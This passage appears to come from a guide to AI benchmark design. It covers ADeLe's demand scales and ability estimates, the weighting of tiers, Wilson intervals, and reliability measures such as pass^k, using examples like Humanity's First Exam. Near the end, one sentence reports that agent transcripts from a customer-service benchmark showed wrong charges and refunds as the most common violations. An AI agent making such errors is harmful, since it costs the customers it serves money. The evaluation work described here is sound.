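Designers can also keep a category that fails the test but claim less for it. Krumdick and colleagues distinguish evaluating a task from evaluating an ability, and a score on plotting tasks is useful to someone who needs plots whether or not plotting is a separate ability. The designers would then label the category "plotting tasks" and not use its score to predict anything else. They would also avoid calling a model "stronger at calculation than at science" when the two scores measure the same thing.

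Grouping tasks by which models solve them, and naming the groups afterwards, is riskier. As with tiers based on fitted difficulty, the designers would have to test the groups on models they had not used to form them. The groups are also hard to name. Epoch AI's analyst first described the second component as skill at agent tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps maths, but a colleague looked at the same weights and recognised Claude's pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

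## Rating each task on separate scales of demand

The decay-curve task needs some science, some calculation and some plotting, and a single tier and category can't record how much of each. Fitted difficulty doesn't record this either, and it can change whenever designers test different models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates every task on many separate scales, each with a written rubric, and then rates models on the same scales. They released it as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

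The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a task together with the rubric for one scale and rates the task's demand from 0 to 5. It repeats this for every scale.
2. Researchers run the model they want to test on thousands of rated tasks. For each scale, they find the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and they call this level the model's ability.
3. To predict how the model will do on a new task, they compare the task's demands with the model's abilities.

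### The scales and their levels

The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists 18 demand scales and one for guessability.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Mental abilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; finding the relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
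| Knowledge (5) | natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics and computing; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (3) | atypicality; volume; unguessability |

Each demand rubric describes the scale, then each level from 0 to 5, with three example tasks per level. A task at level 0 makes no demand of that kind, and the top level, 5+, has no upper limit. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

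Zhou and colleagues wanted a 3 on one scale to be about as demanding as a 3 on any other, so they tied the levels to how many people could solve a task. A task is at level 2, for example, if 95% of random groups of 100 people would include at least one person who could solve it, but fewer than 95% of groups of ten would. (The preprint defines a task's level as the highest number that passes this test, but that must be a mistake for the lowest, because an easy task passes at every level.) The last column follows from the definition.

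| Level | Size of group | Share of people who can solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | less than 0.03% |

The ratings don't seem to fit this definition. One question asks how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long will be after it is enlarged proportionally to a width of 10 cm. Both the human raters and the language model put it at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which would mean that at most 26% of people can answer it. The true share is probably much higher. The levels are therefore more useful for ranking tasks than for estimating how many people could solve them. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists better calibration against human populations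 as future work.

### Harder without needing more ability

Atypicality, volume and unguessability cover things that make a task harder, or easier, without changing how much reasoning or knowledge it takes.

- *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the task has already appeared on the internet, in a textbook or in a test. A model may solve a familiar task from memory, which makes its ability look higher than it is.
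- *Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. If one question contains ten simple additions and the model must get all of them right, the question is harder than a single addition, but its demand for quantitative reasoning is the same. This is the effect that can make a tier of long tasks look like a tier of deep reasoning.
- *Unguessability* is the percentage chance that a blind guess fails. It is 75 for a question with four options, 90 for one with ten, and close to 100 for most free answers. A program works it out from the number of options, so it needs no rubric.

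Zhou and colleagues use the volume scale to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. Shojaee's team gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi with more and more pieces, and took the eventual collapse in scores as a sign that the models don't really reason. The puzzles' reasoning demands stay between about 2 and 4 on ADeLe's scales, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that volume caused most of the collapse. That is plausible, but the puzzles also vary widely in atypicality and in the attention they need, so the ratings can't show that volume alone was responsible.

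### Ratings from a language model

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on the 18 demand scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Each prompt contained one rubric, one task and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a number. GPT-4o rated one task, a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man, 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A single category label, probably "medicine" or "calculation", would have left out most of this information.

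To check the ratings, five people rated 900 tasks, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each task. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the task until they agreed. Otherwise, they took the majority rating. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give, the raters' average agreement with one another was 0.83 before discussion. GPT-4o's average agreement with their final ratings was 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

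These figures indicate weaker agreement than they seem to. On a six-level scale, the usual formula for the index gives about 0.83 when two ratings are one level apart, so an average of 0.86 still allows typical differences of nearly a level. The five raters were co-authors of the paper, and people who had never worked with the rubrics might agree less.

Rating tasks on separate scales doesn't remove arguments about which scale applies, and these can be the largest disagreements. Human raters gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 0 for applied sciences, presumably because they counted it as biology, a natural science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

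### How ADeLe measures a model's ability

Few tasks make only one demand, so Zhou and colleagues measure each ability on tasks where no other demand is rated higher. To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences at level 3, for example, they take the tasks rated 3 on that scale and drop any with a higher rating on another scale. The medical calculation counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5, because that is its highest rating.

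They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 tasks. It solves most, but not all, tasks at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5.

Ability measured this way depends less on the mix of tasks than a percentage score does. Llama solved 62% of those 3,785 tasks. If a designer added 500 copies of each of the 699 level 5 tasks, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. The calculation also uses only one model's results, so testing other models can't change the ability estimate, which avoids the main objection to fitted difficulty.

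The result still depends on the tasks' other demands. A level 3 science task that needs no reasoning and one that also needs level 3 reasoning both pass the selection, although the second is probably harder. A collection with more tasks of the second kind would give the same model a lower measured ability in science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how the demands are combined in their collection.

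The ability estimates for the strongest models depend partly on an assumption. The curve has to fall to 50% at some level, but on some scales the best models still solved well over half of the level 5 tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume a success rate of zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this point a large weight in the fit. An ability of 7 comes from extending the curve beyond the hardest tasks in the collection.

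The 15 models tested were each stronger on some scales than on others. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at finding relevant information and at understanding other minds, although the last result rests on only about 300 tasks. So even if a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, their weakest areas can differ.

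### What benchmarks demand

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. Its tasks may demand abilities it isn't meant to test, or they may all make nearly the same demand, so that its scores can't separate a strong model from a slightly stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues found the first problem in a set of 408 civil service examination questions designed to test logical reasoning. The questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The same is true of the reasoning set in LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, which its designers meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning. Some of these extra demands are unavoidable, because any logic question in words requires reading. They matter when they are as high as the intended demand, since a model could then fail for reasons unrelated to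 logic.

They found the second problem, a narrow range of demands, in TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, three sets of questions about time, so these sets may not show when a model improves. This evidence is less direct, because none of ADeLe's scales measures reasoning about time.

The *Nature* version adds an analysis of 12 benchmarks that researchers have used to argue that language models can or can't reason. Five of them show how widely tasks labeled "reasoning" can differ.

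| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | low | little |
| MATH-500 | mostly 2 to 3 | knowledge of formal mathematics |
| GPQA (expert-written science questions) | around 3 | specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | mostly 3 to 4 | length and unfamiliar tasks |
| OlymMATH, hard set (olympiad maths) | mostly 4 | knowledge of formal mathematics |

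A high score on GSM8K and a low score on OlymMATH don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks test reasoning at different levels.

The comparison is also useful for checking difficulty tiers. Most of the reasoning demands rise from about 3 to 4 between OlymMATH's easy and hard sets, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy set and 13.3% on the hard one. GPQA's harder subset, Diamond, has higher knowledge demands but slightly lower reasoning demands, so a harder subset does not always require more reasoning. Designers can check their own tiers by comparing each tier's average ratings on every scale.

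### Predicting success on new tasks

If the scales capture what makes tasks hard, a task's ratings should predict whether a model will solve it. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to make this prediction from the 19 ratings alone. They tested it on tasks of the same kinds as those in training, then on kinds of task left out of training, and finally on entire benchmarks left out of training.

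The figures below are averages of AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. All the rows are from the *Nature* version except the last, which is from the preprint. (The supplement swaps the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks in two captions, so the table follows its other tables and the preprint.)

| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scales, rated by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
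| All 19 scales, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| All 19 scales, rated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| The six most useful scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| The text of the question, read by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

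The row for one overall rating, in which GPT-4o judged how hard each question was, is the closest thing here to an ordinary difficulty tier. The 19 scales beat that rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where prediction would be most useful. Designers who only want to know which tasks are hard therefore gain much less from the full set of scales than those who want to know why.

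The scales have a clearer advantage in calibration, which measures whether, for example, a model succeeds on 70% of the tasks where its predicted success rate is 70%. On new benchmarks, the predicted and actual rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. To someone deciding whether to trust a model with a batch of work, a reliable percentage may matter more than a slightly better ranking.

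Six scales predict model performance on new benchmarks almost as well as 19. They are knowing what one doesn't know, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and finding the relevant information. But Zhou and colleagues chose the six using results from these same models and benchmarks, which biases the comparison in favour of the six, and the most useful scales differed between model families. A suite about chemistry would presumably need a different set.

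Predictions were worse for reasoning models. In the preprint, the AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of very hard tasks, since a predictor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. If they are right, the problem is worse for the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

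Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure looks like the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is neither an accuracy nor a result on new tasks. Accuracy and AUC can differ a lot. Since o1 solved 84% of the tasks, always predicting success for it would give 84% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

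### A plotting task on four scales

The decay-curve task can serve as an example of a prediction. The ratings and the model's abilities below are invented.

| Scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Chance of success on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences (what a half-life is) | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| Quantitative reasoning (working out the curve) | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Knowledge of formal sciences (writing the program) | 3 | 5 | 88% |
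| Volume | 2 | 4 | 88% |

The last column uses the formula of the one-parameter model, with the task's demand in place of its fitted difficulty. For natural sciences, the ability is one level below the demand, so the chance of success is 27%.

Zhou and colleagues combine the scales without training a predictor by taking an average that gives extra weight to low values. Of the versions they tried, the best ranking came from taking the fourth root of each chance, averaging the roots, and raising the result to the fourth power. Here the roots are 0.72, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97, their average is 0.91, and the prediction is 69%, compared with 75% from an ordinary average of the chances.

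If the task stated the decay formula, its demand for natural-science knowledge would fall to 0, the chance on that scale would rise to 88%, and the prediction to 90%. A designer could test this by running both versions of the task.

But 69% is almost certainly too high. A model that doesn't know what a half-life is will draw the wrong curve, however well it writes programs. Multiplying the four chances, which treats each as a separate way to fail, gives 20%. Averaging over more scales makes the prediction worse, because each scale the model handles easily dilutes the weak one. If the model had a 95% chance on each of the other 14 demand scales, the prediction would be 89%. The published formula also counts guessability as a chance of success, which is 0 for a chart and lowers the figure to 71%. On the researchers' own data, the formula had an average AUC of 0.757, and its predicted success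 rates were off by about 11 points. For a designer working by hand, the lowest chance in the table is more useful than the combined figure because it shows the most likely cause of failure.

### Limits for suites with tools

ADeLe covers text only. It has no scale for judging whether a chart is readable, and none for choosing or calling a tool. The example used knowledge of formal sciences as a substitute for skill with a plotting library, which is a loose fit. Few tasks in the battery require a model to act over many steps, so the evidence for the predictions comes almost entirely from questions answered in one turn. According to the co-author's post, the team plans to add scales for planning, carrying out plans and self-control, meaning the ability to stick to an intention when something in the situation pulls against it.

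Tools can also change a task's demands, as the code interpreter does for the digit-sum question. GPT-4o couldn't account for this because its prompt didn't list the available tools. Designers of a suite with tools should add that list to the prompt. They could also rate each task a second time as if there were no tools. The code interpreter should help most on tasks whose quantitative demand is rated much lower with tools than without, and runs with and without it would show whether it does.

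The scale is also weak at the top. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's strength scored below 75%, a reasonable bar in 2024 but a low one now. They propose adding a second rubric that splits 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, so that old ratings stay valid. Rating the hardest tasks would still be difficult, because they are beyond most people and perhaps beyond the model doing the rating.

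The invented suite is too small for ability curves. About 23% of ADeLe's tasks passed the selection for natural sciences, and about 2% passed for understanding other minds. At those rates, a suite of 240 tasks would have about 56 tasks for the first scale and 5 for the second, spread over several levels. To get ability profiles, the designers could run models on the ADeLe tasks or on ADeLe-Light, a version with 6,179 tasks that gives similar profiles. They could still use the ratings to describe the tasks in their own suite.

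Four scales would probably be enough to start with: quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning, volume, and a new scale for tool use with its own rubric and examples. The ADeLe raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 tasks on one scale, so one person could check all 960 ratings in 10 to 19 hours. If the tier 3 plotting tasks differed from the tier 1 tasks only in volume, the designers could describe tier 3 as longer tasks, or replace some of the plotting tasks with ones that demand more reasoning.

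## Turning results into a score table

To reduce the invented suite's 240 marks to a few numbers for readers, the designers must decide how much each tier counts towards the total, which cells are large enough to publish, and how many times to run each task. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

### Weights and rankings

Take a new pair of hypothetical models, A and B, that have each attempted all 240 tasks once.

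| Tier (invented suite) | Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 120 | 108 (90%) | 96 (80%) |
| Tier 2 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Tier 3 | 40 | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) |
| Average over all tasks | 240 | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Average of the three tiers | | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Model A leads on the average over all tasks, which gives tier 1 half the weight and tier 3 a sixth. Model B leads on the average of the three tier scores, which gives each tier a third. A is 10 points ahead in tier 1 and B is 25 points ahead in tier 3, so they tie when tier 1 has 2.5 times the weight of tier 3. In the average over tasks, it has 3 times the weight. If the benchmark had included nine more tier 3 tasks and both models had kept their success rates in each tier, B would have led on both averages.

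Averaging over tasks is right when the mix of tasks resembles the work the score is meant to describe, for example because the designers drew tasks at random from real requests. The invented suite's mix came from its budget, so its average over tasks doesn't describe anyone's actual work. Weighting tiers equally is a better default for that suite, and for anyone who wants to follow progress from easy tasks to hard ones. But each tier 3 task then counts three times as much as a tier 1 task, so a wrong answer key in tier 3 distorts the total three times as much. The total also becomes noisier, with A's standard error rising from 2.5 points to 2.9 and B's from 2.9 to 3.4.

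Readers who know their own mix of easy, medium and hard tasks should weight the scores by that instead. An office whose requests are 70% easy, 25% medium and 5% hard would expect about 79% from A and 73% from B. A research group with 20%, 30% and 50% would expect 46% from A and 57% from B. They can work this out only if the table gives the score for every tier. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* suggests plotting the results under different weightings, which can reveal a model that is poor overall but best at some kinds of task.

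Weights matter just as much for categories. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, mathematics makes up 41% of that benchmark. A model that gains ten points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere therefore gains about four points overall, and the total doesn't show that the gain came only from mathematics.

### How little a small cell can show

A model that solves 5 of the 10 tasks in a tier 3 cell scores 50%, but its 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true success rate in about 95% of repetitions. The usual method for small samples is the Wilson score interval. For *s* successes in *n* tasks, its centre is (*s* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84), and it extends this far on each side:

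1.96 / (*n* + 3.84) × √(*s* × (*n* − *s*) / *n* + 0.96)

| Part of the invented suite | Solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 cell | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Tier 2 cell | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Tier 1 cell | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Tier 3, all categories | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| One category, all tiers | 41 of 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| Whole suite | 164 of 240 | 68% | 62% to 74% |

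The simpler textbook formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It fails at the extremes, where a model that solves every task gets an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's method avoids this problem. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025), a model scored 100% on anomaly detection, its best category, but that category had only seven questions, so the Wilson interval starts at 65%. The model scored 82% on predicting trajectories, with an interval from 63% to 92%, so it could easily be equally able in both categories.

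These intervals treat the tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks the designers could have written. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the success rate over that larger set "generalized accuracy", and the success rate on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy". Enough repeated runs of the same questions will measure benchmark accuracy precisely, but not generalized accuracy. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a ten-task cell, and half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from chance differences between runs. One run per task gives a standard error of 15.8 percentage points for generalized accuracy. Five runs per task give 12.2, and more runs cannot bring it below 11.2. Running twenty different tasks once each also gives 11.2.

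NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond differed significantly while their generalized accuracy did not. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with only 37 questions, likewise found that the choice of questions added more uncertainty than random variation between runs. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound is the 86th percentile.

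### Deciding which cells to report

Before running any model, the designers can set a limit on the margin of error, the largest that would still leave a score useful. They then publish percentages only for groups with enough tasks to stay within that limit. The margin is widest at a score of 50%, where it is about 98 / √(*n* + 3.84) points for *n* tasks. A limit of 15 points therefore requires at least 39 tasks, and a limit of 10 points requires at least 93.

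With the 15-point limit, the score table for the invented suite can include the total, the four category scores and the three tier scores, though tier 3, with 40 tasks, only just qualifies. None of the twelve category-tier cells qualifies. They can go in an appendix as counts, since readers are less likely to read too much into "5 of 10" than "50%". The limit is a judgement, and a looser one would suit a reader who would act only on very large differences.

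Some recent benchmarks also limit what they conclude from small samples. *QuantEval* (2026) has 660 questions on financial knowledge, 855 on reasoning and only 60 coding tasks, and it draws conclusions only from large gaps in the coding results, such as 0% against more than 50%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether models' advice loses sight of what the user wanted, advises using scores from its cells of about 35 responses only to rank models. Even a cell of 65 responses with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.6%.

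### Finding a weakness by looking everywhere

The lowest of twelve cells may be low only by chance. If each cell has a 95% interval, the chance that at least one of the twelve intervals misses its true rate is about 46% (1 − 0.95^12).

Suppose Model B's true success rate is 45% in all four tier 3 cells, each with ten tasks. There is a 34% chance that B solves two or fewer tasks in at least one cell. Luck alone would typically separate B's best and worst cells by about three tasks, or 30 points. A report that B "struggles with hard plotting" could easily come from this random variation.

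If the designers suspected a weakness in plotting before seeing any results, they can test that one cell with an ordinary interval. If they noticed it afterwards, they can correct for having twelve cells by dividing the 5% error rate by twelve, which gives 99.6% intervals. A score of 5 out of 10 then has an interval of 16% to 84%. Testing the models on 20 new tasks written for that cell is much more convincing. If B's true rate is 45%, it has only a 2% chance of solving four or fewer of them.

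### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The intervals around A's and B's totals are a poor guide to the difference between them, because both models attempted the same tasks. In a statistical guide written at Anthropic for evaluators, Miller (2024) gives formulas for measuring such differences. When tasks are scored right or wrong, the designers can just look at the ones on which the models disagree, as in the comparison with and without tools.

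In tier 3, B solved 18 tasks and A solved 8. If B solved all 8 of A's tasks and 10 others, the models differ on 10 tasks and B won them all, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If they solved entirely different tasks, the split is 18 to 8, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 7.5% of the time. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the designers publish the result of every task.

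If we treat the two sets of results as independent, both overall leads are smaller than their margins of error. A's lead of 0.8 points has a margin of about 7.5, and B's lead of 5 points under equal weights has a margin of about 9. The models are about equally good overall, but A is probably better on easy tasks and B on hard ones.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, uses intervals to identify the models it can't reliably distinguish from the leader, which is more useful than a bare ranking. But treating models as tied whenever their intervals overlap is too cautious. If two independent scores each have a margin of 6 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 12 points, but a gap of 8.5 is already significant.

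### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs can also distinguish two models with the same average. Suppose two more hypothetical models, C and D, each run the suite four times.

| Model | Average score | Solved at least once in four runs | Solved in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C solves the same 60% of tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 97% | 13% |

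Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run, pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. For a task that a model solves with probability *p*, these are *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. Pass@*k* matters when something can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has tests, and pass^*k* matters when the model works unattended.

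Model C's owner can find out which tasks it fails and send those elsewhere, but D's owner can't. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this argument to support running each task five times. It draws on a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only slightly. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid, but their results on each table question were more consistent from run to run.

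For agents, the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average score but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

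If a model solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the simplest estimate of pass^*k* is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which is too high on average when luck affects the runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses this estimate and reports 11.8% for GPT-5.2, although the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs from the *n* observed that contain only successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching formula for pass@*k*, 1 minus the share of sets that contain only failures.

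Even the unbiased estimate is misleading for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row are all satisfied. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula is right on average because it gives 20% after nine successes and 100% after ten. Designers should therefore average it over many tasks or count the tasks solved in every run.

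When tasks give partial credit, successes can't be counted until the benchmark sets a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sets it at 0.75. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 hardly changed the ranking on pass^3 (a rank correlation of at least 0.89), but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. The invented suite's plotting checklist also gives partial credit, so it needs a fixed pass mark too.

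A model's consistency can also vary by type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides its tasks by whether the agent should carry on, change course or stop. Over three attempts, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should carry on, and Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on tasks where it should stop. On tasks that required a change of course, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

Five runs of the invented suite would cost about $1,200 per model at a dollar a run. For each tier, the designers could then report the average score, the number of tasks solved all five times and the number never solved. Treating the 1,200 results as independent would understate the margin of error. With the even split of variance assumed earlier, a model averaging 68% would appear to have a margin of 2.6 points, when the real one is about 4.6. The usual remedy is a bootstrap. A program draws 240 tasks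 at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five results for each, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does this with its 507 tasks.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, scores models mainly on consistency. It has 544 simple questions in 20 subcategories, such as following a formatting rule or counting objects in a picture, and models answer them without tools. One question shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

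The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions correctly in all four attempts, 16 answers in total. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model answered every question six times. The scores are probably estimates from those six runs, since the best score, 92.4%, does not correspond to a whole number of families.

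| Model or group | Single try | Every family member, every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Top five models | 96% to 98% | 85.8% on average |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | within the top five's range | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | not given | 18.6% |

The top five models solved every family at least once. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Kelly and colleagues conclude that single-attempt benchmarks hide how often models fail at simple tasks.

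The test is less harsh on the best model, Astra, than its 16 answers per family suggest. If Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8% chance on each answer would give it all 16 correct in only 70% of families (0.978^16). It got all 16 correct in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families, perhaps ten or so. That pattern is closer to Model C's than to Model D's, and a developer can track down this kind of unreliability. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

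To be included, a seed also had to make at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, fail at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore show how models do on simple questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, not on a random sample of easy questions, so everyday reliability is probably higher. The human comparison has a flaw like GAIA's. People averaged 90.8% on the seeds, but each seed was kept only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly, so the average could not have fallen below 75%. The average is also for a single try, so the comparable figure is Astra's 97.8%.

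Scores by subcategory would be nearly useless here because the average subcategory has fewer than seven families of similar questions. Causal reasoning has two and arithmetic has three. Because the questions in a family are so alike, the number of families matters more than the number of questions. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the published intervals are computed by resampling whole families for this reason. Under the 39-task rule, there are enough families to report separate scores for those with images (79) and those with only text (57).

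### What a published table should state

Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, lists a container, a harness that may drive hundreds of tool calls, and often a model judge among the parts of one agent benchmark. Since the harness alone can reorder models, a table needs to state, in its columns or notes:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the date of the runs;
- the harness and its version, the tools, and the limits on time, messages and tokens;
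- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is the average, the best attempt or success every time;
- the grading rules, including the judge model and the treatment of crashes;
- the cost of the whole run and the cost per solved task;
- the number of tasks behind each score, and the weights in the total;
- the intervals, and whether they cover the choice of tasks, luck between runs or both.

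The number of attempts is the item most often missing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. Princeton University asks evaluators to release full transcripts as well as the results for every task. In its own study, transcripts from a customer-service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The final scores could not show this.

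*Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding, has a score table that can be checked against this list. The table reports an overall score and scores for four categories. The extract below covers the five systems that answer in text, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Overall | Understanding | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0 (57.1–64.9) | 44.3 (35.7–52.9) | 69.7 (62.1–76.7) |
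| Cosmos3-Nano | 60.2 (56.5–63.9) | 45.0 (37.9–52.1) | 63.2 (56.1–70.3) |
| RynnBrain-8B | 51.2 (47.3–54.9) | 45.7 (38.6–52.9) | 44.1 (36.2–52.5) |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 47.4 (43.9–51.1) | 34.3 (27.9–40.7) | 50.0 (42.0–58.1) |
| SenseNova-Vision-7B | 46.8 (42.6–51.0) | 43.6 (36.4–51.4) | 46.8 (37.6–56.0) |

The table handles intervals and weights well. According to the notes, the intervals come from 10,000 resamplings of the questions and don't include variation between runs. The total gives equal weight to each group of similar questions, not to each category. Weighting the four categories equally would put GPT-5.4 at 61.3 and Cosmos3-Nano at 60.0, and the order of the five models would stay the same.

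The table has no columns for cost, reasoning settings, the number of attempts or the number of questions. All five Understanding scores are multiples of 1/140, which suggests that category has 140 questions. If so, RynnBrain-8B leads Understanding by only one question over Cosmos3-Nano and two over GPT-5.4, and a headline about its superior understanding would be wrong. All five models score lower on Understanding than overall, so GPT-5.4's 17-point drop more likely reflects harder questions than a weakness specific to that model, even though the interval for its Understanding score excludes its overall score. GPT-5.4 leads RynnBrain-8B by 26 points in Interaction, with intervals far apart, so that lead is safe to report.

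## Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and saturation

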